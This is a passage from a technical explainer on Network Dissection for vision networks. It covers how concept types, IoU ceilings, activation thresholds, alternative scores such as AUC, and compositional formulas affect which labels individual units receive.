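The rotated units also show that judging a unit by eye can be misleading. For one random mixture, the pictures with the highest activations all seemed to show heads, much as they did for the original head detector. But the mixture was less consistent outside the top pictures, so its IoU across the whole dataset was lower.

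### Why single units stand out in some networks

A likely explanation for the result is ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero. A network applies ReLU to each unit separately, so rotating the units first can destroy information that rotation alone would preserve. In the two-unit example, applying ReLU after the rotation would change the dog's values from 2.83 and −2.83 to 2.83 and 0. Undoing the rotation would then give 2 and 2, half dog and half window, instead of the original 4 and 0.

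*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the same contrast in a very small network. If the middle layer has no ReLU, rotating its weights gives an identical model, so nothing favours one set of axes over another. Adding ReLU makes the individual units special directions, which the paper calls a privileged basis.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes to a layer before ReLU are equivalent to a linear change after it. The only ones are reordering the units, multiplying each unit by a positive number, and combinations of the two. None of these mixes one unit with another, so Godfrey and colleagues predicted that single units would have an advantage over mixtures where a network applies ReLU, and that the advantage would disappear where it does not.

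They tested this on three networks trained to recognise objects. The first was a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks add their result to their input and then apply ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without the ReLU after that addition. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function after the addition. They rotated the blocks' output as Bau and colleagues did and measured the share of units with an IoU above 0.04.

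As Godfrey and colleagues rotated the layer, the share fell in the normal ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt. They did not expect the rise, and their theory does not explain it, since without ReLU one would expect single units and random mixtures to do equally well.

Two other studies support the idea that such functions make certain directions special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduces functions that favour directions other than the single units, and after training, the networks' activations clustered around those directions instead. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that units that tend to be active when the others are inactive score higher on a separate measure of interpretability. ReLU makes this pattern easier to produce by setting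 many values to exactly zero.

The rotation result from AlexNet therefore does not hold for every layer of every network. Both networks without ReLU on the block outputs also had far fewer matching units than the normal ResNet-50, whichever way Godfrey and colleagues rotated them. A low count in such a layer could mean the network has learned few of Broden's concepts, or it represents them in directions that align with neither single units nor random mixtures of units.

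## What does labelling several types of concept reveal that object labels alone would not?

A researcher with only object labels would have found almost nothing in the first layers of AlexNet and would have misread several comparisons between networks. Readers can easily check this because Bau, Zhou and their colleagues broke down many of the early Network Dissection results by concept type.

### From colours to objects, layer by layer

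Zhou and colleagues compared the method's labels with the phrases that Mechanical Turk workers had written for the units of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters judged its phrase valid. The table sorts these units by type of description, for the five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5):

| Layer | All units | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
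|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1, but only 35 of the 194 in conv5. The interpretable share of a layer's units rises from 2% in conv1 to 45% in conv5 if only object labels are counted, but from 59% to 76% if all six label types are. Most of the rise seen with object labels alone would therefore come from the choice of labels.

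Including colour and texture labels in a dataset doesn't guarantee that they fit the units. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of the interpretable units in conv5, but for only 37% of those in conv1 and 26% of the texture units in conv1. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures were good enough to describe only a minority of the conv1 units.

Labelling parts as well as objects can reveal that the number of parts matched peaks in an earlier layer than the number of objects. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested individual units in a VGG-16 network with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours. The last convolutional layer matched 51 objects and 22 parts, while the layer two steps earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts. Object labels alone would have shown only the rise in objects. One would expect this order if the later layers build objects out of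 parts, although the counts don't prove that they do.

The same study also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer that matched the most object and part concepts, 41 units matched parts and 19 matched whole objects, so object labels alone would have missed most of the units that matched a concept.

### What the network was trained to do

Bau and colleagues also compared AlexNets trained on different tasks. Some learned from human labels, while others were self-supervised, meaning that the right answers came from the training data itself. For example, one network learned to put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, and another learned to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame.

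The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A researcher with only object labels could easily have concluded that these networks had learned little that people have words for. The texture labels suggest that they had learned something simpler, and Zhou and colleagues think that recognising textures might be enough to colour in a grey photograph or track something through a video. The network trained on sound did develop some object and part detectors, which makes sense if it helps to recognise the people and cars that make the sounds.

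The network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. The simpler explanation is that its input contains no colour, so its units cannot respond to colour directly. Bau and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires, but this task requires the network to predict colour. In either case, the result is a useful check on the method that only colour labels make possible, because the method did not report many colour detectors in a network that could hardly have had them.

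### How the network was trained

AlexNet is usually trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. When Bau and colleagues trained a scene network without dropout, accuracy barely changed (49.2% instead of 50.0%), but conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With object labels alone, they would have missed the increase in texture detectors, and the layer would only have seemed less interpretable.

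Labelling several types of concept also helps to trace how a unit develops. In conv5, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Bau and colleagues looked for signs that these units had started out as texture or material detectors and found none. They could not have tested this with object labels alone, because an early texture detector would have looked the same as a unit that matched nothing.

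Zhou and colleagues found units that changed from one type of concept to another when they took a network trained on objects and continued training it on scenes. One unit that responded to white dogs was labelled "white", then "crystalline" and finally "waterfall". With object labels alone, the change from dogs to waterfalls would look odd, but the colour label shows what the two have in common. Of the layer's 256 units, 117 changed concept. Zhou and colleagues judged that 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. Only 13 moved to a similar type of object, and 8 showed no clear pattern.

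Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered very slightly to make it give wrong answers, has an effect much like removing dropout. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied Network Dissection to three network designs trained with and without it. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training produced 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. AlexNet and ResNet-50 changed in the same direction. Object labels alone would have shown the drop in object detectors but not the increase in colour and texture detectors.

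However, the type of a unit's label does not reliably show how the network uses the unit. Chen and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 67% matched the shape in the adversarially trained networks, compared with about 25% in the standard ones. The adversarially trained networks therefore relied less on texture, even though they had more texture detectors.

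Chen and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and found that units with texture labels also mattered for recognising shapes. One AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Zeroing this unit changed the network's answer on 18 pictures it had classified by shape and 22 it had classified by texture. Chen and colleagues conclude that the categories need relabelling and that the dataset should also include simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

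### One layer, counted by type

MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and Zhou developed Network Dissection, published a list of all 256 conv5 units in a scene network, with the best label and IoU for each. It appears to be the same AlexNet that people described, because the units for cars, airplanes and snowy mountains have the numbers that Zhou and colleagues give. Of the 256 units, 102 reach the 0.04 cut-off. Counting them by type gives:

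| Concept type | Matched units | Different concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 53 | 32 | grass, car |
| Texture | 35 | 20 | grid, chequered |
| Scene | 8 | 7 | cockpit, closet |
| Part | 3 | 3 | wheel, crosswalk, head |
| Material | 2 | 1 | food |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | red |
| Total | 102 | 64 | |

(The total of 64 counts "skyscraper" twice, as an object and as a scene.)

Removing the texture labels would leave 35 units without a label, about a third of those matched, and would cut 20 of the 64 concepts. With object labels alone, 53 units and 32 concepts (half the list) would be certain to remain.

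These are minimum figures, because the list shows only the best label for each unit. Without part labels, the wheel unit might still match "car" and the head unit might match "person". Between 53 and 102 units would therefore pass with object labels alone, and finding the exact number would require the scores for each unit's second- and third-best labels.

Colour seems far more useful for describing units in conv1 than in conv5 of the same network. People described 36 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 by colour. In conv5, only one unit would lose its label if colour were removed. Eight more conv5 units have a colour as their best label but score below 0.04, a cut-off that may be harder to reach for some types of concept than for others. A researcher who chose the vocabulary by looking only at the last layer would therefore leave out colour, even though it matters most in conv1.

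### When a unit fits two types

Because each unit gets the label with the highest IoU, a new concept type can do more than fill gaps. Consider two hypothetical units:

| | Best object | Best texture | Label with objects only | Label with both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | "window", 0.02 | "chequered", 0.08 | none | "chequered" |
| Unit B | "window", 0.06 | "chequered", 0.08 | "window" | "chequered" |

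Adding textures gives unit A a label it would otherwise lack. Unit B already had one, and it may have been the better description.

Adding a type of concept can never reduce the number of matched units if the pictures and activation thresholds stay the same, because a unit's highest score on a longer list of concepts is at least as high as on a shorter one. It can reduce the number of unique detectors, though. If unit B and a unit labelled "building" are both relabelled "chequered", the two units match one concept instead of two.

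In practice, adding texture labels also changes the thresholds, because Broden's textures come with their own photographs, which count towards each unit's activation threshold. If unit B responds very strongly to photographs of chessboards, adding them raises its threshold. Its active area in street photographs then shrinks, which changes its score for "window".

Bau and colleagues show two disagreements of this kind in conv4 of the scene network. People called one unit "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered". They called another "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk". Broden has suitable labels, since the list for conv5 includes "windowpane", "lined", "striped" and "banded", but other labels scored higher.

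Both answers are reasonable in each case, because a building covered in windows looks chequered and a crosswalk is a set of parallel lines. The chosen label is not always a texture, since "crosswalk" names a thing and "horizontal lines" describes a pattern. Deciding between the answers would require pictures that separate the two descriptions, such as a single large window, or a chessboard with no building.

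Colour and texture labels can compete in the same way. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) shows an early-layer ResNet-50 unit that Network Dissection labels "veined" but three other labelling methods appear to describe as green. Broden has a label for green, so this again looks like one type of label outscoring another.

There is some evidence that Network Dissection assigns texture labels too often in conv5. People described 23 of the layer's units as textures, but the method gave texture labels to 35 units that passed the cut-off. At least 12 of those 35 must be units that people described as something else or could not describe convincingly. Raters also accepted the method's label for only 39% of the texture units in this layer, compared with 75% of the object units. Removing texture concepts from the dataset would remove all 35 labels, but losing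 some of them may therefore matter little.

### More concepts, more accidental matches

A larger vocabulary also gives each unit more chances to match something by accident. Suppose an irrelevant concept has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0.04 for a given unit, and that the concepts are independent. With n concepts, the chance of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each concept by accident, and these matches are independent, its chance of matching at least one is 5.7% for Broden's 584 objects and 11.3% for all 1,197 concepts. In a layer of 256 units, about 15 would be expected to match an object by accident, and about 29 to match something in the full vocabulary. The true probability is unknown, and real concepts overlap, but the number of accidental matches should grow with the list.

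However, vocabulary size alone cannot explain the texture matches. Textures are only 47 of the 1,376 entries in Broden's table. If every entry were equally likely to match by chance, textures would account for three or four of the 102 matched units instead of 35. Some of these matches could occur because textures are easier to match. Their masks fill the whole picture, and a unit that is generally more active on close-up patterns will cover more of every texture photograph.

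The random rotation described earlier is a partial control for this, since it removed most of the unique detectors without shortening the list of concepts. But the 80% drop is for all concept types combined. Comparing the drop for textures with the drop for objects would help show whether texture labels are worth including. The rotation is also a poor baseline for layers without ReLU on their output, where Godfrey and colleagues found that it did not reduce the number of matching units.

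A more direct control would keep the units and shuffle the labels. The researcher would give each texture photograph another photograph's word, keeping the number of photographs per word the same, and then score the units again. For objects, the researcher would swap whole sets of masks between photographs, which preserves the masks' sizes and positions. Any unit that still passed the 0.04 threshold would have passed by chance. If 35 units matched the real texture labels and 30 matched the shuffled ones, the texture labels would be nearly worthless. If only 2 matched the shuffled ones, the concern about the texture labels would be largely resolved.

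### Do the patterns hold for newer networks?

Most of these counts come from networks designed between 2012 and 2017. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. A convolutional network's first layer can respond only to small areas, which helps explain why its units detect colours and textures. A transformer could in principle detect whole objects in its first layer.

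No one appears to have published mask-based counts by concept type for vision transformers. The closest substitute is *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which compared four transformers with a ResNet-50 using CLIP-Dissect. This method relies on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture, and CLIP-Dissect gives each unit the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most. The pictures included all 63,305 from Broden, but the method did not use Broden's masks, so the results cannot show whether a unit responds to a stove or to the kitchen around it.

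Dorszewski and colleagues found the familiar order in all four transformers. Colours were the largest category in the first layer, where one transformer had 19 units labelled "green", but they had almost vanished by the last layer. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones.

The result describes only the mix of concept types. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units that scored above their layer's average, which left a mean of roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer. Because each layer had its own cutoff, it is hard to say whether the early layers are less interpretable than the late ones.

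*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) also gives some support for including scene labels. It reports that in a transformer trained on object labels, the most interpretable units tended to respond to places, such as kitchens and highways. A label set limited to objects would have had no names for these places, though the observation comes from selected examples rather than a count.

The 2017 finding that self-supervised networks had few object detectors may not apply to newer networks. DINOv2, one of the four transformers, learned from 142 million photographs without human labels. Yet its share of object units rose steeply in the last layer, and its late layers had a very high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things. Another self-supervised transformer, which learned to fill in missing parts of pictures, was more like the old AlexNets, with textures and materials accounting for almost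 half of the labelled units in its middle layers. The shortage of object detectors in 2017 may therefore have been due more to the tasks and networks of the time than to the absence of human labels.

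## Can a score for a colour be compared with a score for an object?

A score for a colour can't be compared directly with a score for an object, because the highest IoU a unit can reach with a concept depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers, and colours cover far more of it than most objects do. Network Dissection nevertheless ranks a unit's scores for "red", "dog" and "kitchen" in one list and keeps the highest.

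### The highest score a concept can reach

Suppose a unit is active on a share q of the pixels, and a concept's masks cover a share p of them. The shared area cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the area in either cannot be smaller than the larger. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

A unit reaches this ceiling if its outline lies entirely inside the masks or contains all of them. The ceiling is 1 only when p and q are equal.

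Network Dissection sets q at 0.005. For a unit to pass the 0.04 cut-off, its concept must cover more than 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 of the pixels (0.02%) and less than 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125 (12.5%). No unit can count as a detector for a concept outside that range, however well it responds to it.

By the same formula, a unit needs an activation coverage of (0.04 / 1.04) × (1 + p/q) to reach a score of 0.04. The figures below are calculated from these formulas and Broden's totals and are not published results.

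| Concept | Share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Activation coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| Average texture | 2.1% | 0.235 | 20% |
| Object covering 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 7.7% |
| Average scene | 0.21% | 0.43 | 5.5% |
| Small, rare object | 0.017% | 0.033 | out of reach |

Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers an eleventh of the pixels. The texture and scene rows assume that each picture has one label and that all labels are equally common, with 47 texture words and 468 scenes. The last row is for a hypothetical object that fills 1% of each of 500 pictures, out of 30,000 with object labels.

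A unit therefore fails if 70% of its active area is on an average colour, but passes if 8% is on a mid-sized object. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can never have a detector, and black, grey and brown may be that common. The only colour that passed in the published list of conv5 units was red, which is probably rarer than average in photographs, so the list is weak evidence that few conv5 units respond to colour.

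When Zhou and colleagues loosened the activation threshold, the labels of units for paintings and horses both changed to "brown". As q rises from 0.5% to 4%, the ceiling for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, while the ceiling for an object that covers 0.1% of the pixels falls from 0.2 to 0.025. Some of the change in labels could therefore come from this arithmetic and not from what the units respond to at lower activations.

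These ceilings are more certain for colours than for other types, because Network Dissection fixes q over the whole dataset. Every picture has colour labels, so q stays close to 0.5% for colours (enlarging the maps changes it slightly). Only texture pictures count towards a texture score, and a unit can be much more or less active on those pictures. The ceiling for an average texture is 0.94 if the unit is active on 2% of their pixels, and 0.047 if it is active on 0.1%.

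The different limits on colour and object scores matter when a researcher compares the number of colour detectors with the number of object detectors in one layer, or labels a unit with whichever colour or object scores highest. They matter little when the researcher compares the colour detectors of two networks, since the same limits on colour scores apply to both.

### Labels that fill the picture

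Scene labels can also lower a unit's score because their masks cover the entire picture. A unit can identify kitchens perfectly by responding to one distinctive part, such as the stove. If the stove fills 3% of each kitchen picture and the unit is active on exactly that area, its activation coverage for "kitchen" is 100% but its detection accuracy is 3%. Its IoU with "kitchen" is therefore 0.03, so it fails, even though its IoU with "stove" would be 1.

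In AlexNet's conv5, each map has 169 positions, so one active position corresponds to about 0.6% of the picture. To pass for kitchens, a unit needs at least seven active positions in the average kitchen picture, even if it is never active anywhere else. Eight units in the published list passed for a scene, but the requirement favours units that respond to large areas over units that respond to a small clue.

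Texture labels also cover the whole image, but the effect is usually milder because the texture itself often covers it too. For example, a unit that detects stripes can be expected to respond all over a close-up of striped cloth.

An outline drawn around an object shows where the object is, while a label for a whole picture shows only that the concept applies to it. To get a high IoU with a scene label, a unit must be active even in places that may have nothing to do with its ability to recognise the scene. A low IoU therefore means different things for objects and scenes. A low IoU with "dog" means that the unit's active area is a poor outline of dogs, but a unit with a low IoU with "kitchen" may still be an excellent sign of kitchens.

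### What human raters made of the labels

Zhou and colleagues had people judge the labels for the interpretable units of the scene-trained AlexNet. Three people had written a phrase for each unit and rated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common phrase if people agreed and the one rated with the most confidence if they did not.

For each of these units, raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, in random order, and the raters did not know which were which. The table gives the percentage of Network Dissection's labels that they accepted, followed by the percentage for the human phrases:

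| Units that people described as | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 44 / 92 | 53 / 80 | 55 / 82 | 42 / 84 | 67 / 100 |
| Texture | 26 / 68 | 58 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 54 / 81 | 39 / 96 |
| Material | – | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 89 / 78 | 75 / 100 |
| Part | – | – | 85 / 92 | 71 / 94 | 75 / 88 |
| Object | 0 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 57 / 84 | 65 / 83 | 75 / 90 |
| Scene | – | 50 / 25 | 53 / 67 | 29 / 71 | 86 / 81 |
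| All | 37 / 82 | 56 / 76 | 54 / 83 | 59 / 82 | 71 / 91 |

Overall, raters accepted more of the human phrases than of Network Dissection's labels in every layer. But the comparison favours the human phrases, because a unit entered the test only if raters had already accepted its human phrase once. The test therefore excluded units that people could not describe, even if Network Dissection had found a good word for them.

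Some of these percentages depend on very few units. In conv5, Network Dissection's apparent lead on scenes is a difference of one label, with raters accepting 18 of its 21 labels and 17 of the 21 human phrases. The gap on textures is much harder to dismiss, because raters accepted about 9 of Network Dissection's 23 labels and 22 of the human phrases. For the 114 object units in the same layer, the two sources' acceptance rates differed by only 15 percentage points.

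Bau and colleagues blame the poor result in conv1 on the limits of Broden's vocabulary. The ceiling on colour scores may also have contributed, because a correct colour name can lose to a worse label of another type. A unit whose active area lies entirely on an average colour scores 0.055 for that colour. If 30% of the unit's active area also has an average texture label, and the unit is active on 0.5% of the texture pictures too, the texture scores 0.061 and becomes the unit's label. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show raters the best colour label for each conv1 unit, even where a label of another type scored higher.

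Like the people who named units by eye, these raters saw only the strongest patches, so they could not tell when a label was too broad. A rater could accept "kitchen" for 15 patches of stoves, although the unit would score badly against the full kitchen masks. The ratings are therefore good evidence about whether a word fits a unit's strongest responses, but they do not show how much of the concept the unit misses.

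### Choosing a threshold for each concept

One way to raise the highest possible score is to adjust the size of a unit's active area for each concept. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) try many activation thresholds for each pair of unit and concept and keep the best. A unit for red can then have a large active area when tested on "red" and a small one when tested on "traffic light".

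With plain IoU, this freedom creates the opposite bias. At a low enough threshold, a unit is active everywhere, and its IoU with any concept equals the concept's share of the pixels. Every unit could score at least 0.09 on an average colour without responding to colour. Losch and colleagues therefore average the IoU of the active area with the concept and the IoU of the inactive area with everything outside the concept. A unit that is active everywhere scores zero on the second IoU, so its average is half its plain IoU.

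They tried both scores on a network that labels street scenes, after adding a layer whose channels they had trained on particular concepts, so the right answers were known. In Broden, "painted" covers 1,087.5 pixels per picture on average and "hair" only 93.8. The channel trained on hair matched "torso" best and "painted" second under plain IoU, but "person" best and "hair" second under the averaged score. Switching to the averaged score also changed the best match for a channel trained on lampshades from "painted" to "shade", and for one trained on wood from "brown" to "wood".

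These are four selected channels (the last was for feet), and their reported scores are not fully consistent. An average of 0.55 for "hair" requires a plain IoU of at least about 0.09, yet "torso" was reported as the best label by plain IoU, with a score of 0.07. The two calculations must therefore have differed in more than the averaging. The corrected labels are clearly more sensible, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new score.

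The averaged score is also biased by concept size, though less so. A unit that is never active scores (1 − p)/2, because its inactive area is the entire dataset. That is almost 0.5 for a rare concept and 0.455 for an average colour. The difference of 0.045 is about as large as the margin by which "hair" exceeded 0.5, so a rare concept can still score higher than a common one partly because it covers less area.

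Losch and colleagues also avoid a single cut-off for detectors. They take each unit's best score, count the share of units that exceed each possible cut-off from 0.5 to 1, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Doubling this area gives a number between 0 and 1, which they call the Area Under inspectability Curve, or AUiC:

AUiC = (2/K) ∫ N(ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

Here K is the number of units and N(ξ) is the number whose best score is at least ξ. The measure avoids a cutoff that separates a unit scoring 0.039 from one scoring 0.041, but different layers can get the same result. A layer where one unit in ten scores 1 and the rest score at most 0.5 has an AUiC of 0.1, and so does a layer where every unit scores 0.55. AUiC also counts units rather than concepts, so units that match the same concept each raise it. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual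 Explanations* (2023) combines ideas from AUiC and the count of unique detectors in two further measures.

Separate thresholds help most with units whose values have an unusual distribution. Losch and colleagues built a layer whose channels output only 0 or 1. For such a channel, the top-0.5% rule can set the threshold at 1, which no value exceeds. In one such layer, Network Dissection's default settings labelled 4 of 25 channels, while Losch and colleagues' method labelled 20.

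Using the labels to choose the threshold gives a less definite answer about what the unit does. Trying many thresholds also gives each concept more chances to match by accident. Losch and colleagues measured how stable a match is as the threshold varies, on a scale where 1 means that the threshold makes no difference. In three layers of an ordinary street-scene network, the result was between 0.03 and 0.10, compared with about 0.94 for the channels that output only 0 or 1. Most matches in the ordinary layers therefore depend heavily on finding the right threshold.

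### Measuring without a threshold

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) drops both thresholds and masks. Its method, INVERT, usually averages a unit's activation map into one number per picture. It then pairs each picture that has the concept with each picture that lacks it, and calculates the share of pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher number. This share is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is a standard measure of classifiers. A perfect unit scores 1 and a useless one about 0.5, whether the concept is common or rare.

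AUC removes the ceiling and suits scene labels, since a unit that responds strongly to stoves can score highly on "kitchen" without being active on the floor. But AUC doesn't depend on where in the picture the unit is active. If every kitchen picture has a stove and no other picture does, "kitchen" and "stove" get the same AUC, even though masks would distinguish them.

AUC also tends to favour rare concepts. Suppose 10 pictures in 10,000 show a lamp, and a unit ranks 100 pictures without lamps above all of them and every other picture below. The AUC is 0.99, although only 10 of the unit's top 110 pictures show a lamp. (AUC also fails one of the tests with altered labels that Oikarinen and colleagues ran.)

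Bykov and colleagues recognise the problem and let the researcher set a minimum share of pictures that each description must cover. For one ResNet-18 unit, a description of three kinds of large vehicle covered 0.3% of the pictures and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the best description was a broader group of vehicles with an AUC of 0.82. The researcher must therefore choose a new cut-off, and this choice affects whether a unit gets a narrow or a broad name.

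Choosing labels by AUC instead of IoU changes them a great deal. Bykov and colleagues compared the two on the ADE20K part of Broden, using a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In its fourth block of layers, the labels chosen by IoU had an average IoU of 0.058 and an average AUC of 0.84, while those chosen by AUC averaged 0.006 and 0.90. In the third block, the labels chosen by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above chance.

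For one unit in the third block, the best label was "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC, though "ocean" had an IoU of 0. Bykov and colleagues count this against IoU because ocean pictures were among those that activated the unit most. However, they appear to have ranked the pictures by average activation, which AUC also uses. A unit that is moderately active all over a picture of the sea can have a high average without reaching the top 0.5% of its activations at any position. "Ocean" may therefore describe the unit's average response well even though "car" describes some of its peaks.

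### Comparing scores with chance

The average raw IoU of randomly chosen wrong labels varies from one setting to another. Bykov and colleagues gave such labels to the output units of two networks. The average IoU was 0.0077 for an object-detection network and 0.0007 for a segmentation network tested on the ADE20K part of Broden, so a chance-level score for the first network would be eleven times chance level for the second. The average AUC was 0.50 for both.

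Dividing each IoU by the value expected from random overlap would put colours at an even greater disadvantage. Under the earlier table's assumptions, that value is 0.0048 for an average colour and 0.0015 for an average scene. A perfect colour unit would then score about 12 times chance, and a perfect scene unit about 285 times chance. Dividing by the ceiling instead would give every concept a maximum of 1, but it would also greatly magnify accidental overlaps with concepts whose ceilings are tiny, which are often those with the fewest pictures.

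Bykov and colleagues use a significance test, which estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance. One deliberately poor description had a p-value of 0.35, or about one time in three, while INVERT's descriptions of the same unit all had p-values below 0.005. The test identifies labels whose results could easily be due to chance, but it cannot show that a label is good, because with tens of thousands of pictures even a very weak preference is statistically significant. A researcher who tested all 1,197 of Broden's concepts at the usual 0.05 level would also expect about 60 to pass by chance, and so would need a much stricter threshold.

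### Trying the measures on units with known concepts

Each output unit of a trained classifier stands for a known class, so researchers can check which measure names it correctly. Bykov and colleagues did this for three networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. INVERT named 73% to 87% of the output units correctly, and Network Dissection only 19% to 20%. But this test was well outside Network Dissection's intended use, because the units give one number per picture instead of a map, and the masks were just rectangles around the objects. For two networks whose outputs do have maps, Network Dissection named 95% of the units correctly in both, while INVERT named 99% in one and 95% in the other.

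Oikarinen and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on comparability. They ranked every pairing of a unit with a concept in a single list by score, so a measure did well only if correct pairs outranked incorrect ones across different units and concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88 over the settings they tried, IoU 0.81 and AUC 0.77. Correlation here compares the unit's full range of values with the presence of the concept, so it needs no activation threshold. The researchers suggest that IoU loses some accuracy because no single threshold suits every unit.

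IoU's result is respectable, but the version tested was more favourable than Network Dissection's. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the activation threshold for each setting by its performance on a small sample of units, whereas Network Dissection fixes it at 0.5%. Their image datasets, such as ImageNet and Places365, also have labels for whole pictures. The ranking therefore supports correlation as a measure for concepts of different frequencies, but it does not show how to compare an outline of a dog with a label that covers an entire kitchen.

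## What if a unit matches several labels, or a concept needs several units?

Network Dissection gives each unit one name, but a single label can't always describe what a unit responds to. For example, a unit may respond to both white cats and white dogs, which no single Broden label covers. A network may also recognise dogs without a dedicated dog unit, by combining the activity of many units, none of which outlines dogs well by itself.

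### Describing a unit with a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces Network Dissection's single label with a logical formula and keeps the rest of the scoring. The formula combines label masks pixel by pixel. "Dog OR cat" covers pixels with either label, "dog AND white" covers pixels with both, and "dog AND NOT white" covers dog pixels without the label "white". The result is another mask, so the researcher can compute its IoU with the unit as usual.

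Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels: 80 on white dogs, 80 on white cats, 10 on other dogs, 10 on other cats and 20 on other white things. The dataset has 200 dog pixels and 200 cat pixels, and half of the pixels in each group are white. It has 2,000 white pixels in total.

| Description | Pixels in the mask | Shared pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 2,000 | 180 | 0.09 |
| dog | 200 | 90 | 0.29 |
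| dog AND white | 100 | 80 | 0.36 |
| dog OR cat | 400 | 180 | 0.43 |
| (dog OR cat) AND white | 200 | 160 | 0.67 |

Network Dissection would name this unit "dog" or "cat", which tie. The formula scores more than twice as high as either.

Trying every formula takes too long. With 1,197 concepts and three ways to join them, there are about 15 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. It starts with the ten best single labels, joins each to every label, measures the IoU of the results and keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. In the example, "white" is a poor description by itself, but the search can add it in the third round because every round tries every label.

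They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields as well as bullrings, but excluded football fields. The unit responds to most kinds of sports ground, so "bullring" was a misleading name for it.

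Another unit got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which combines two object labels with a colour label. With object labels alone, the formula would have been "water OR river", which leaves out that the unit is mostly active on water that isn't blue.

### Why the labels have to overlap

AND is only useful if some pixels have more than one label. Annotators rarely give a pixel two object labels, so the mask for "dog AND cat" is practically empty, and "dog AND NOT cat" is practically the same as "dog". With object labels alone, formulas are useful for little except listing alternatives with OR. Adding colour, part and scene labels makes the other operators useful because these labels can apply to the same pixels as object labels.

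Broden supports only some of these combinations. ADE20K's pictures have scene, object, part and colour labels, so a formula can include "table AND bedroom". But "table AND wood" is empty, because the pictures with material labels have no object labels. Textures and materials can combine only with colours. OR is also a problem when it joins label types from different sources. If no picture has both texture and object labels, it is unclear which pictures should count towards a score for "striped OR dog". Mu and Andreas avoided this by using only the ADE20K part of Broden, which left them 1,105 concepts and no textures or materials.

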